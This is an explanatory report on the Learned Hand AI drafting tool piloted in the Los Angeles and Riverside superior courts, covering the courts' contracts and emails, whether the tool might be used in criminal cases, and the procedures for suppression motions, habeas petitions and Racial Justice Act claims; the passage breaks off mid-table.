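# CalMatters' reporting on possible use of the Learned Hand AI clerk in California criminal cases

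## What is Learned Hand, and what are the two courts testing?

Learned Hand is an AI tool that writes research memos and draft orders for judges. On 26 May 2026, Mihalovich and Johnson reported in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, for the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, that the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing it. Contracts and emails CalMatters obtained raised the possibility of later use in criminal cases. Neither court's policy required anyone to tell the parties about the tool unless AI had written an entire document.

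California's trial courts are called superior courts. Each of the 58 counties has one, which hears both civil and criminal cases, from unpaid debts to murder. Los Angeles County's is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers in 36 courthouses.

### From filings to a ruling

Much of a trial judge's work is ruling on motions, which are requests for a court order. Suppose a company facing a civil suit asks for summary judgment, which would end the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. The company files a brief with its legal argument and attaches contracts, sworn statements and transcripts of witness interviews. The other side files an opposition with its own evidence, and the company replies. These filings can run to hundreds or thousands of pages, and the judge may have several other motions to hear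 the same day.

Often a research attorney, a lawyer the court employs to study filings for its judges, reads the filings first. The research attorney works out what the two sides disagree about, checks whether the cases they cite support their claims, looks for law that both sides missed, and writes a memo for the judge, sometimes in the form of a draft ruling. The judge uses the memo and the filings to prepare a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that many California judges publish shortly before the hearing. The lawyers argue about the tentative ruling at the hearing, and the judge can adopt, change or drop it. If neither side objects, it often becomes the order.

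Much of the decision has therefore taken shape before anyone speaks in court. Learned Hand drafts the memo and the ruling, which is why its critics care about it even though a judge still signs everything.

### The company and its product

Shlomo Klapper founded Learned Hand in 2024. The company is named after a famous judge on the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. Klapper clerked for Judge Steven Menashi on the same court, practiced commercial litigation at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and worked as a deployment strategist at Palantir, the data-analysis and surveillance technology company, according to a conference biography, Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*.

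Learned Hand sells only to courts. In August 2025 Learned Hand (2025) announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's work with the court's own on past cases. The company now says trial courts in ten states also use it. The word "use" calls for some caution here, because Klapper's biography lists the Los Angeles court among those where the technology is "currently deployed", while a spokesperson for that court told CalMatters that it was "several months, if not years, away from implementing this type of tool".

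Most of the public detail about how the product works comes from the company. The fullest description is a vendor listing, Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, and the steps below follow it except where another source is cited. They are the company's account of what the software does, not evidence of how well it works.

A judge or research attorney uploads the papers for a motion, or the software takes them from the court's case management system. The software then extracts the relevant facts from the record, sets out each side's arguments and identifies the issues in dispute. For the summary judgment motion above, a useful result would be a list of the facts each side asserts, with the page of evidence that supports each one.

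The analysis then depends on the type of motion, because the legal tests differ a lot. On a demurrer, an objection that the complaint states no valid legal claim, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and looks at no evidence, whereas a summary judgment decision depends on the evidence. The company has therefore built separate workflows for summary judgment, demurrers, motions to compel (requests that the judge force the other side to hand over information) and preliminary approval of class-action settlements. These are all civil motions, and a criminal motion would presumably need its own workflow.

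The software then produces a draft, which may be a research memo, a proposed order or an analysis of a single issue. It links citations to their sources, so the user can select a statement and see what supports it. The user can also ask follow-up questions and edit the text. The software can use samples of a judge's earlier writing to structure the arguments and the draft, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), a summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, so a draft can already sound like the judge who is supposed to scrutinise it.

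The software is supposed to check citations in both the lawyers' filings and its own output, confirming that each cited case exists, that the page reference is right, and that the court's holding supports the point it is cited for. KFI AM 640, citing the company's website, reports that a feature called Deep Verify compares every sentence of a generated order with the sources cited. Klapper also promotes the tool as a check on lawyers, and *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes it as "flagging when lawyers bend the truth".

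These checks vary greatly in difficulty. Anyone with a legal database can confirm that a case exists, but it takes legal judgment to decide whether its holding supports a particular sentence in a brief, and lawyers often dispute such questions. When the software flags a citation as "mischaracterized", it gives an answer to a question that the judge may have to decide.

Mihalovich and Johnson report that Learned Hand runs on a combination of language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A language model is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to a request. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact. A notorious example in legal work is a citation to a court case that does not exist.

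In response to this problem, Klapper says the platform is "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. The three suppliers trained their models on far more than verified law, so "closed" must refer to the sources the platform gives the models to work from. That should make invented cases much rarer. It does less to prevent a model from misreporting what the right case held, which is presumably why the company also checks sentence by sentence. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported in May.

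Judge Lawrence Riff, who supervises the civil division in Los Angeles, has given some confirmation from the customer's side that these features exist. In June, he told the lawyers Kabateck and Karnikian (2026) on the podcast episode *Not if, but when* that the tool hyperlinks every citation to its source and flags case law that is hallucinated or overstated.

### Who uses it, and for what

The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026, and Learned Hand announced it on 18 March with statements from the court's leaders. Six civil judges and their research attorneys have access, under a contract worth roughly $314,000 that should run into early 2027. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, told CalMatters that the judges and attorneys mainly use the tool for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings. The court expects to use it mostly on civil motions, including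 those for summary judgment and approval of class-action settlements.

The court's representatives have given answers that are hard to reconcile about whether these judges are using AI drafts to decide real cases. In March, the court's position was that a judge must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, which suggests that some drafts would become tentative rulings. Slayton's description followed in May, along with a spokesperson's statement that testing used motions judges had already decided and was kept separate from live cases. In June, Riff said fears that judges were drafting orders with generative AI were misplaced, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). In *No horror here*, an article for the same legal newspaper, Riff wrote of a tool that "might, someday, help" judges and research attorneys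 with first drafts. In a September letter, Riff described the court as evaluating AI "as a research tool" (Riff, 2026, *Los Angeles Superior Court*).

The most charitable reading, which is probably close to the truth, is that the judges have the tool draft rulings on old motions and compare the drafts with what they actually decided. On that reading, Slayton was describing the task being tested, and Riff was denying that the tool does it in pending cases. But the contract also allows testing on live cases, and people outside the court have to rely on its word about whether this happens. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know that the tool is being tested on their cases.

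Riverside's pilot is much smaller. The court signed a $10,000 agreement in February. Seven attorneys who work on civil and probate (wills and estates) matters have access to the tool, and they mainly use it to draft research memos. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said they were "kicking the tires on the product" and were not using it for tentative rulings.

Riverside has not let the software draft tentative rulings, though that limit may be narrower than it sounds. A judge who relies on its memo for the facts, the law and the strength of each side's argument has already taken in most of what goes into a tentative ruling.

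To find out which motions might be worth automating, Klapper asked the Riverside executives for a list of those that caused "the most pain". One of them, Sarah Hodgson, replied with the motions "that want to drive us into retirement". The civil ones included discovery motions, which are disputes over what information each party must give the other, and motions over attorney fees. The exchange also covered criminal matters.

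### The workload argument

Court leaders want help because civil filings have grown much faster than the staff who deal with them. The Daily Journal's *Judges warn of mounting strain on California courts at defense counsel seminar* (2026) reports figures that Ricardo Ocampo, the assistant presiding judge in Los Angeles, gave to defence lawyers in May 2026. The court received 170,000 civil filings in 2022 and 295,000 in 2025, a rise of nearly three quarters, and Ocampo expected about 355,000 in 2026 if the trend continued. Roughly 155 judges handle civil matters, so each received an average of about 1,900 new cases in 2025, in addition to those still open from earlier years.

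According to Legal Newsline, a study by an outside analytics company, Lex Machina, also found that the superior courts of Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County received more civil suits in 2025 than in any year since 2016.

The number of filings is only a rough measure of workload, however. Ocampo attributed much of the increase to debt collection, claims over defective cars, personal injury and wrongful termination. A collection suit that the defendant never answers needs no research memo, while one contested employment case can produce several long motions. California uses a formula to estimate how many judges its trial courts need. In August, a committee of the Judicial Council of California (2026), the body that sets policy for the state's courts, proposed an update that draws on a study of how more than 650 judicial officers spent their time and on separate data from Los Angeles.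 Ocampo said that under existing statewide benchmarks, Los Angeles should have substantially more judges on civil cases than it does.

For this tool, the number of research attorneys may matter more than the number of judges. Riff told Kabateck and Karnikian that research attorney capacity determines the delay between the filing of a motion and its hearing. If that is right, software that shortened the preparation of a memo could bring hearings forward without new judges. James Rigali, a judge in Santa Barbara County, also complained at the May seminar that "we don't have enough research attorneys" to examine every discovery dispute as the court once did.

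Riverside's court is also short-staffed. Judge Francisco Navarro told the same audience that 45 retired judges were sitting in its departments, and described periods when civil judges had to take over criminal trials that had reached the last day they could lawfully begin.

Klapper goes further than the judges. Courts might be able to hire more people, Klapper told CalMatters, but hiring would not keep pace with "the exponential increase that's coming". Klapper sees an AI clerk for every judge and staff attorney as the only solution. The reasoning rests on what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper to use that total consumption goes up. By this reasoning, if a chatbot can write a complaint for free, many more people will sue. Klapper already links the growing number of people who file civil cases without a lawyer to tools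 like ChatGPT.

This claim has some support. Rigali said that people without lawyers were increasingly filing AI-generated motions that burden court staff. But the causes Ocampo listed are ordinary kinds of lawsuit, and Ocampo did not blame chatbots for them. There is little evidence so far that AI-generated filings explain today's backlog. The claim is more plausible as a forecast, and Klapper more or less presents it as one, saying "The system is drowning and the flood hasn't even started."

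Even if the shortage is severe, this tool might not relieve it. A research attorney who has to check each sentence of a generated memo against a thousand-page record might save a lot of time or hardly any, depending on how often the memo is wrong and how hard the mistakes are to find. Galkin said that Riverside had set no thresholds for expanding the pilot because the core question for now was "Does this help staff".

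## What do the documents say about criminal cases?

Neither court has announced that it will use Learned Hand in criminal cases, but there is some evidence that one of them might. The Los Angeles court's contract permits it. Emails in Riverside show a vendor and a customer discussing the idea. Two judges' memories of a talk at a luncheon suggest that senior criminal judges had it in mind. None of this shows that anyone has used the software in a criminal case.

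### Where the records came from

Cayla Mihalovich and Khari Johnson reported the story as part of the AI Accountability Network, an initiative of the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism. The project is based on the premise that governments have a poor record of disclosing the automated systems they use, so the reporters looked for undisclosed uses. That is a reason to read their framing with some care, but the Los Angeles court has confirmed an important part of what they found.

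CalMatters sent public records requests to superior courts across the state, and 51 of the 58 had responded by publication. About a dozen of those said they used AI-powered tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

California's Public Records Act does not cover the courts, so people who want a court's records rely on rule 10.500 of the California Rules of Court. The rule gives the public access to "judicial administrative records", including contracts, policies and correspondence about how a court runs itself. It excludes adjudicative records, which include whatever a judge uses in deliberating on a case. Mihalovich and Johnson write that the courts' AI policies came from records requests, but they say only that CalMatters "obtained" the emails and other documents. The rule covers records like a vendor contract and an executive's emails with the vendor, so CalMatters probably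 got these documents through records requests too.

A reporter can use the rule to get the contract, but a draft ruling that the software wrote for a judge would probably be exempt as an adjudicative record. The public can therefore find out what a court may do with the tool much more easily than what any judge has done with it.

No copies of the contract, the Riverside agreement or the emails appear to be public. Outsiders know them from the reporters' descriptions and from the comments of a few people who have read them or who speak for the courts. This is a modest problem for the emails, because the article quotes the phrases that matter, but a bigger one for the contract. When reporters write that a contract "allows" something, the text could be a clause authorising that use, a list of products the company offers, or a schedule of phases that each need the court's approval. Each would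 support a quite different conclusion about what the court wants.

### The Los Angeles contract

According to Mihalovich and Johnson, the contract includes a roadmap for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. It also allows the tool's use on motions to suppress, which ask the judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search or seizure, and on motions for post-conviction relief, which ask the court to undo or change a conviction or sentence.

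The evidence for post-conviction relief is the stronger of the two. In March, two months before CalMatters published, KFI AM 640, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the contract made limited use on such applications possible. A court spokesperson then confirmed to CalMatters that the contract would permit use on Racial Justice Act petitions, which are one form of post-conviction relief. The 2020 law lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the ground of racial bias.

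The company also seems to offer this work to courts in general. In *Keep humans on the bench*, retired Los Angeles judge John Kralik (2026) notes that Learned Hand's website lists post-conviction relief among the motions the software can handle, along with summary judgment and motions in limine (requests to settle before trial what evidence the jury may hear). The contract may therefore include post-conviction relief because it was on the company's list of services, without anyone in Los Angeles asking for it.

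The reference to motions to suppress first appeared in the CalMatters article. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, reviewed the contract and talked to the reporters about both motions, so a misreading is unlikely.

Nothing in the reporting suggests that the contract requires the court to test anything in its criminal division, and buyers often pay for options they never use. But if the contract already covers suppression motions, court leaders could decide internally to begin testing Learned Hand on them, and there would be no new contract for a reporter to request.

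The court seems unlikely to use the tool in criminal cases soon, at least under this contract, which runs for one year and should end in early 2027. In May, the court said it was months or even years from implementing such a tool. If that estimate is right, the contract may well expire before the court reaches the criminal part of the roadmap. Because the roadmap covers three more divisions in a one-year agreement, it seems to reflect the vendor's hopes more than the court's schedule, though only the text could show who wrote that part.

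Los Angeles is paying about $314,000 for Learned Hand, or more than $52,000 for each of its six judges, while Riverside is paying $10,000 for seven attorneys. Nobody has published the pricing terms, so the difference could come from the volume of filings, the features or bargaining. One plausible explanation is that Los Angeles is paying for development as well as access. Kabateck and Karnikian describe Learned Hand as a tool the court "is developing", and Klapper told CalMatters that the company would have to build any Racial Justice Act module with the court.

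Judges seem to have had little part in negotiating the contract's criminal provisions. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, told CalMatters that she had learned only recently that the tool might be used beyond the civil division. She said ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. Court administrators presumably negotiated the terms with the company, so the provisions are weak evidence that the judges who hear criminal cases wanted them.

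### The Riverside emails

Mihalovich and Johnson do not report any criminal provision in Riverside's agreement. Their evidence about Riverside is the email exchange between Klapper and the court's executives, Galkin and Hodgson.

Klapper proposed that the court start with one common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". Klapper also asked the court for a list of painful motions, giving the Racial Justice Act as one example. The court replied about two weeks later, pointing Klapper to "things with the largest paper records" on the criminal side. Its examples were death penalty habeas petitions, in which prisoners on death row ask a court to find their imprisonment or sentence unlawful, and parole revocation, in which a court decides whether someone has broken the terms of release.

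Klapper brought up racial bias claims, and the court brought up death penalty cases. The promise to "expand quickly" is vaguer than those examples make it look, because it could have meant expanding from one civil motion to another.

The court chose its criminal examples by the amount of paperwork involved. That was a natural response to Klapper, who had asked which tasks were painful, because death penalty cases have some of the longest records in the system. But a missed fact could also do the most harm in those cases, and nothing in the quoted exchange shows anyone asking which tasks a court could safely hand to software.

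The emails are very weak evidence that the Riverside court decided to use Learned Hand in criminal cases. Answering a vendor's question about tedious work committed the court to nothing, and the attorneys who later got access all work on civil and probate matters. The emails are better evidence of interest than the Los Angeles contract, because someone at the Riverside court had to think about which criminal matters to suggest and write them down, whereas a clause can stay in a contract because nobody removed it.

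### The judges' luncheon

The most specific account of how a court might use Learned Hand in criminal cases comes from two judges' remarks, not from a document. Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales lead the criminal branch of the Los Angeles court and tour the county's courthouses each year to discuss operations and workload with other judges. Some judges first heard of the Learned Hand contract during the March 2026 tour. At a luncheon, Verastegui and Rosales said the tool could assist with Racial Justice Act petitions in the future, according to Mihalovich and Johnson.

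This account relies on two judges who spoke on condition of anonymity. One said that after a prisoner filed a petition, the tool could produce a tentative decision, which the judge would consider in deciding whether to deny the petition or let it go forward. The other remembered the presentation and would not trust the tool even to summarise such a petition. Mihalovich and Johnson cite both judges on the presentation but only the first on the use of AI drafts to screen petitions.

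Both witnesses dislike the idea, and the article includes no comment from Verastegui or Rosales. Those two might remember a passing answer to a question where their colleagues remember a proposal, and the article cites no slides, recording or memo that would show which it was. It attributes one judge's anonymity to judicial conduct rules and doesn't explain the other's. Kralik, writing about another anonymous judge in the *Los Angeles Times* report, argues that judges may speak publicly about the administration of justice if they do so with decorum. If Kralik is right, a judge who was in the room could still go on the record.

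Still, the account is believable. It describes the software drafting a provisional ruling on a petition, as it already does for civil motions. The court's spokesperson agreed that the contract permits such use. The denials that CalMatters reported are about the court's plans, not about whether the talk took place.

### How the official statements compare

The table sets what officials told Mihalovich and Johnson beside the documents and the other accounts.

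| Document or account | Official statement | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| The Los Angeles contract allows testing on live cases | The court tests on motions that judges have already decided | Yes, if the court has not used the permission |
| The Los Angeles executive officer says judges use the tool to help draft tentative rulings | The court tests on motions that judges have already decided | Only if these are practice drafts |
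| The Los Angeles contract permits use on Racial Justice Act petitions | The court has no plans for such use | Yes |
| Two leading criminal judges spoke of such use at a luncheon | The court has no plans for such use | Yes, if they were describing a possibility |
| Riverside suggested death penalty and parole cases to the company | Riverside does not know whether expansion is likely | Yes |

Only the second row contains a real conflict, and both sides of it come from the Los Angeles court. The court's announcement of the pilot adds to the problem. In March, Learned Hand wrote that selected judges would get research, analysis and drafting help as they prepared for and managed "cases before them". The Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reported the court's announcement in similar terms, so this was not just loose wording by the vendor. A case before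 a judge is a pending case, and judges prepare for motions before deciding them.

The most likely explanation is still that judges are only producing practice drafts on old motions, but it fits the March announcement poorly. The court may have planned to offer help with pending cases, then limited the pilot to decided ones after critical coverage. Both the March and May statements would then have been true when officials made them, although nobody at the court has described such a change. Or the judges may be using the tool to research and summarise pending motions but to draft rulings only on old ones, in which case the spokesperson's answer about "testing" was accurate but incomplete.

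The software works from case files, so there should be a record of which files it received and when. Comparing those dates with the dates of the rulings would show whether it had worked on undecided motions.

The court's use of the word "research" causes some of the confusion. In the March announcement, Slayton, the court's executive officer, said that any exploration of AI was limited to "administrative or research support", but the same announcement lists drafting assistance for judges. That month the court's chief spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., compared the tool to research attorneys and law clerks, who also help with drafting, KFI AM 640 reported. "Research support" must therefore include drafts, and Riff's description of AI as "a research tool" in September did not rule out draft rulings either.

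Klapper and Slayton told CalMatters in interviews that the Los Angeles court had no plans to use the tool on Racial Justice Act petitions. The spokesperson later confirmed by email that the contract permits this use, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way". These denials are consistent with the contract, because a court can have permission to use a tool without planning to. But they cover only Racial Justice Act petitions, not motions to suppress or other kinds of post-conviction relief. Most people would also call a roadmap for testing in the criminal division a plan of some sort.

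Slayton's fuller answer is probably the best guide to what the court intends. The tool will stay in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable", and the court will review it every quarter. In effect, the court plans to evaluate the tool on civil motions before considering whether to move it elsewhere.

That condition is hard to judge from outside, however, because officials would not describe in detail how they would decide whether criminal or family use was safe. The spokesperson said the court holds the software to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Those standards are sensible, but the court has not said what error rate would be too high, or indicated that the tool would face a stricter test for a motion to suppress than for a class-action settlement. A court could find the tool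 good enough under these standards because users were satisfied after a few months, without measuring how often it was wrong.

Klapper's statements differ more in tone than in substance. Klapper wrote to Riverside about expanding quickly and gave the Racial Justice Act as an example of painful work, but told CalMatters that a Racial Justice Act module was "a very fraught decision" and that criminal work called for more hesitancy and more guardrails than usual. Founders tend to sound bolder with customers than with reporters. The denial concerned Los Angeles and the emails went to Riverside, so the two do not contradict each other. Klapper also described what would have to happen "if" the company built such a module, which implies that it had not done so by May.

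Galkin's statement that Riverside does not know whether it will expand is consistent with the emails, which show a wish list rather than a decision. CalMatters' summary slightly overstates the evidence when it describes both courts as "deciding whether it can be used in high-stakes criminal cases". The description is fair for Los Angeles, which has a roadmap and quarterly reviews, but the published evidence for Riverside is one reply to a vendor.

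### Has criminal use begun?

By early December 2026, no report had surfaced of the Los Angeles or Riverside court using Learned Hand in criminal cases. In March, KFI AM 640 reported that the Los Angeles court was not using the software in any criminal proceeding. In May, Slayton said the software would stay in the civil division until the court had evaluated it, and Riverside had given access only to civil and probate attorneys. In September, Riff wrote that human judges would always make the decisions in the Los Angeles court's cases and that the court was still evaluating AI.

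Riff runs the civil division, and the September letter is about AI and judging in general, so the last official statements specifically about criminal cases date from May, more than six months earlier. If either court had started using Learned Hand in criminal cases since then, outsiders might not have noticed, because neither court's policy would normally require it to tell the defendant, and the drafts would probably fall outside the public records rule.

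Even so, criminal use has probably not begun. The Los Angeles court had made it conditional on an evaluation of the civil pilot, which still had months to run. A test on criminal motions would also be hard to keep secret, because it would involve judges and research attorneys who handle criminal cases, and two of the court's judges had already talked to a reporter because they were unhappy about a remark made at lunch.

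The next useful evidence may come in early 2027, when the Los Angeles contract is due to end. If the court renews it, the new contract should also be open to a request under rule 10.500. If the criminal provisions are still there after a year of testing and a public argument over them, it will be harder to explain them as items from a vendor's catalogue.

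## What would the tool do in a criminal case?

The contract and the emails mention motions to suppress, petitions for post-conviction relief (including Racial Justice Act petitions), death penalty habeas cases and parole revocation. Nobody has published a workflow for any of these, so the best guide to what the tool would do is Learned Hand's work on civil motions, where it turns the filings into a memo or draft ruling.

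How well the tool would carry over to criminal cases depends mostly on how much of the decision is based on written documents. On a motion to suppress, the most important evidence is usually a police officer's testimony, which the judge has not yet heard when the software writes a draft from the filings. On a prisoner's petition, the judge may only ever see documents, and often no lawyer has helped write them.

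### Motions to suppress

Section 1538.5 of the Penal Code sets out the grounds for a motion to suppress evidence. If the police had no warrant, the defendant argues that the search was unreasonable. If they had one, the defendant can argue that it was invalid on its face, that it lacked probable cause, that the police took things it did not describe, or that they carried out the search unlawfully. Under a ballot measure voters passed in 1982, California judges can generally exclude evidence from an unlawful search only where the federal Constitution requires it, so most of the argument is about the Fourth Amendment.

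The ruling often decides the case. A prosecutor who can't use the drugs as evidence in a possession case has little left to present at trial, and defendants often plead guilty when they lose the motion.

If the police had a warrant, the defendant has to show what was wrong with it or with the search, but if they had none, the prosecution has to justify the search. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *People v. Williams* (1999), the defendant first points out that the police had no warrant, the prosecution offers a justification such as consent or an emergency, and the defendant then explains why that justification fails. In civil cases, the side that files a motion usually has to make the case for it, so a draft that followed the civil pattern for a warrantless search would put the burden on the wrong side. In a close case, that could change the result.

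The judge must then hear evidence on any disputed fact that matters. The prosecution normally has to call the officer as a witness, because the police report is not enough if the defence objects. The defence lawyer cross-examines the officer and may call other witnesses.

Before this hearing, an AI memo could usefully list the recognised exceptions to the warrant requirement and check the cases each side cites. Afterwards, the software could help by drafting an order from the transcript and the judge's own findings. But having it write a tentative ruling before anyone has testified would be a problem.

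In an invented case, an officer stops a car at night for a broken tail light. According to the police report, the officer shone a flashlight through the passenger window, saw a clear bag of white powder on the floor, opened the door and seized the bag. The driver moves to suppress the powder, and the prosecutor repeats the report's account in opposing the motion.

The software receives the motion, the opposition and the report. Its draft states that the officer saw the bag through the window, and links that sentence to the second page of the report. An officer who sees apparent drugs in a car from a lawful position has probable cause to search it and generally needs no warrant, so the draft proposes denying the motion. The draft summarises the papers accurately, and every citation is good.

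At the hearing, the officer first gives the same account. When the defence lawyer goes through the stop step by step, the officer says the door was already open when the flashlight lit up the bag. This changes the legal question, because opening the door to look inside was itself a search. The officer needed a justification before doing it, and a broken tail light is not one. The prosecutor can still argue that the driver had leaned toward the floor and the officer reasonably feared a weapon. That argument has its own legal test, which the draft does not discuss because nobody had raised the argument in the papers.

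The judge now has a polished ruling whose central fact is in doubt. Changing "denied" to "granted" would not fix it, because the judge has to decide which part of the testimony to believe, rewrite the findings and consider a new legal theory. A research attorney's memo could go out of date in the same way. Learned Hand's sentence-by-sentence check would not catch this problem, because it compares the draft with the documents, and here they match.

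A safer memo would leave the finding open. It would explain what follows if the officer saw the bag before opening the door, what follows if it was afterwards, and which questions the judge should listen for.

An appeal would probably not correct a mistake about when the officer saw the bag. The California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Glaser* (1995) that appeal courts accept the trial judge's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. The appeal courts then decide for themselves whether the search was reasonable on those facts. They also accept implied findings, so if a judge denies the motion without explanation, they assume the judge believed the testimony that supports the denial.

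In the invented case, the officer gave two accounts under oath. If the judge signs the draft, the appeal court will very likely uphold its finding, because the officer's first account supports it. Appeal courts defer to such findings because they assume the trial judge weighed the testimony. If the finding came from a draft written before the testimony, that assumption is false, but the appeal judges couldn't know this unless someone told them about the draft.

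### Habeas petitions

Courts often decide a habeas petition on the written filings alone. *McIntosh v. Superior Court* (2025), a California Court of Appeal decision, sets out the usual procedure for claims such as false evidence at trial or new evidence of innocence. The prisoner states the facts in detail, swears to them, and attaches any reasonably available supporting documents, such as pages of the trial transcript.

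The judge then decides whether those facts, if true, would entitle the prisoner to relief, which is known as the prima facie showing. The judge also checks for procedural bars, such as rules against repeating an earlier petition. At this stage the judge does not decide whether the prisoner is telling the truth, unless the court's own records contradict the petition. The judge may ask the prosecution for an informal response, which can show that the claim has no merit, and the prisoner can reply.

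If the claim survives, the judge issues an order to show cause, which requires the state to defend the conviction or sentence in formal pleadings. In an ordinary case, a prisoner who cannot afford a lawyer has a right to one only from this point on. The judge holds an evidentiary hearing if the two sides still dispute facts that matter.

The initial screening is the obvious place to use an AI draft. The software could pick out the claims in a rambling petition, find the relevant pages of an old trial record, compare the petition with earlier ones and draft the order. Some of this would help prisoners, because a tired reader can easily miss a good claim deep in a petition. But the screening test is unusual because the judge must assume that the prisoner's facts are true. A draft that favors the police account because it seems more convincing would therefore be wrong, however sensible it sounds.

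Unless the case involves a death sentence, a prisoner generally cannot appeal a superior court's denial of a habeas petition but can file a new petition in the Court of Appeal. The judges there decide legal questions afresh, so they defer much less to a denial based only on written filings than to a finding about an officer's testimony. This review helps only prisoners who understand the superior court's mistake well enough to file again.

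Death penalty petitions have separate rules on counsel, and a lawyer normally drafts the petition and reads the ruling for the prisoner. In 2016 voters passed Proposition 66 to make capital punishment "more efficient" (*In re Jack Wayne Friend*, California Court of Appeal, 2022, quoting an earlier case). The measure sends most of these petitions to the trial court that imposed the sentence. The record can run to tens of thousands of pages, so a good search tool could save a lot of work, but a summary that left out one juror's note or one laboratory report could hide the whole claim.

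These cases may also become rarer. According to KQED's *Bonta Says California’s Death Penalty Is Unconstitutional, Won’t Defend It* (2026), the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, is seeking to commute hundreds of death sentences, and the attorney general has asked a court to stop prosecutors from seeking new ones.

Riverside's executives mentioned parole revocation in the same email, but it is a very different kind of proceeding. The judge holds a hearing at which the person on parole has a lawyer. The standard of proof is lower than at a trial, and the judge can accept more second-hand evidence. A parole officer's written report can therefore strongly influence the decision, and so could an AI summary of it. The danger is similar to the one in the suppression example, except that here the report may itself be evidence.

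### What counts as a violation of the Racial Justice Act

The Racial Justice Act forbids the state to base a conviction or sentence, or the pursuit of one, on race, ethnicity or national origin. The current text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1071* (2025) reproduces, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Penal Code section 745, a defendant can prove a violation in any of four ways:

1. A judge, a lawyer in the case, a police officer involved in it, an expert witness or a juror showed bias against the defendant because of race, ethnicity or national origin. This can have happened outside the courtroom.
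2. One of those people used racially discriminatory language about the defendant in court during the trial, or otherwise showed such bias there, whether or not on purpose.
3. The defendant faced a more serious charge or conviction than similar people of other races who had done similar things, and prosecutors in that county more often sought or obtained more serious convictions against people of the defendant's race.
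4. The defendant received a harsher sentence than similar people convicted of the same offence, and the county's sentences show a pattern by the race of defendants or of victims.

The defendant never has to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. California's legislators deliberately broke with federal law on this point and rejected *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) by name. In that case, the United States Supreme Court accepted that statistics indicated a racial disparity in death sentences but still upheld McCleskey's death sentence.

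The claims about charging and sentencing depend on data that neither a prisoner nor a drafting tool is likely to have. A judge may consider statistics but cannot require statistical significance, and must consider whether biased policing shaped the figures. Comparing "similarly situated" people also takes judgment, because their cases must be similar in relevant ways but need not be identical. Software that has only the petition and published case law could correctly report that the prisoner has offered no adequate comparison, even though the reason is that the prosecutor has the files needed to make one.

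The Act partly addresses that problem by letting a prisoner ask for the state's records before filing a petition or while one is pending. In *Castro v. Superior Court* (2026), the California Court of Appeal described the test for these requests as the least demanding in the Act. The prisoner has to give specific facts that make it plausible that a violation "could or might have occurred". A Kern County judge had refused Ruben Castro's request for homicide records, but even the state's lawyers conceded that Castro had met the test.

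Claims about language pose a different difficulty. The Act covers language that "to an objective observer, explicitly or implicitly appeals to racial bias", including coded words and comparisons with animals. It exempts neutral physical descriptions and speakers who are repeating someone else's relevant words. Legislators also listed examples that courts had failed to recognise, including "predator", "thug", "ghetto" and "hood". None of these words mentions race, and some have innocent uses, so the reader has to know who said them, about whom, and what they have meant in the past.

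The California Supreme Court's June 2026 rulings show how hard this can be even for experienced judges. In one case, the prosecutor told jurors a story about a journalist who sees a placid Bengal tiger in a zoo and then a snarling one in India. CalMatters (2026) reported that the story was meant to illustrate the difference between Anthony Bankston, a Black defendant, in court and on the street. The court reversed the death sentence but left the murder conviction in place. In its opinion, quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center, the court wrote that the story "should no longer be told in California courtrooms", whatever the intent behind it.

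The California Supreme Court split 4–3 in *People v. Chhuon*. The majority rejected the claims under the Act, but the other three justices thought the prosecutor had used Cambodian cultural and religious stereotypes to portray a defendant as a failed immigrant and a failed Buddhist, the Daily Journal reported. The justices had full briefs and the whole record and still disagreed, so no one can test a drafting tool on the hard cases simply by checking its answers against an agreed key.

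The law is also changing quickly, and a tool would have to keep up. The California Courts Newsroom's *California’s Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026) reports that two justices argued the June rulings raised the bar for proving violations and let "harmless" ones go without a remedy. In *Assembly Bill 1958* (2026), the advocacy group Initiate Justice supported a bill to make clear that the Act covers plea bargains, but the bill stalled in May. The tool would also have to identify which decisions a judge may cite, because California does not normally allow courts to rely on unpublished opinions. *Castro* bears directly on the issue, but it is unpublished, so a draft order generally could not rely on it.

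### Who can file, and what they have to show

When the Act took effect in 2021, it applied only to cases that had not yet reached judgment. Legislators opened it in 2023 to people sentenced to death and some people facing immigration consequences, in 2024 to people serving felony sentences, in 2025 to people whose felony convictions became final in 2015 or later, and in 2026 to anyone with a felony conviction, however old. This expansion helps explain the wave of petitions that Mihalovich and Johnson describe, and why a court might want help with them.

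The table lists the steps a prisoner's petition goes through in court. The last column is a guess at what the software could do, based on its work in civil cases.

| Step | What the prisoner must show | What an AI draft might propose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the state's records | Specific facts that make a violation plausible | Which records to release |
| Appointment of a lawyer | A plausible allegation of a violation, and no money for a lawyer | Appointment or refusal |
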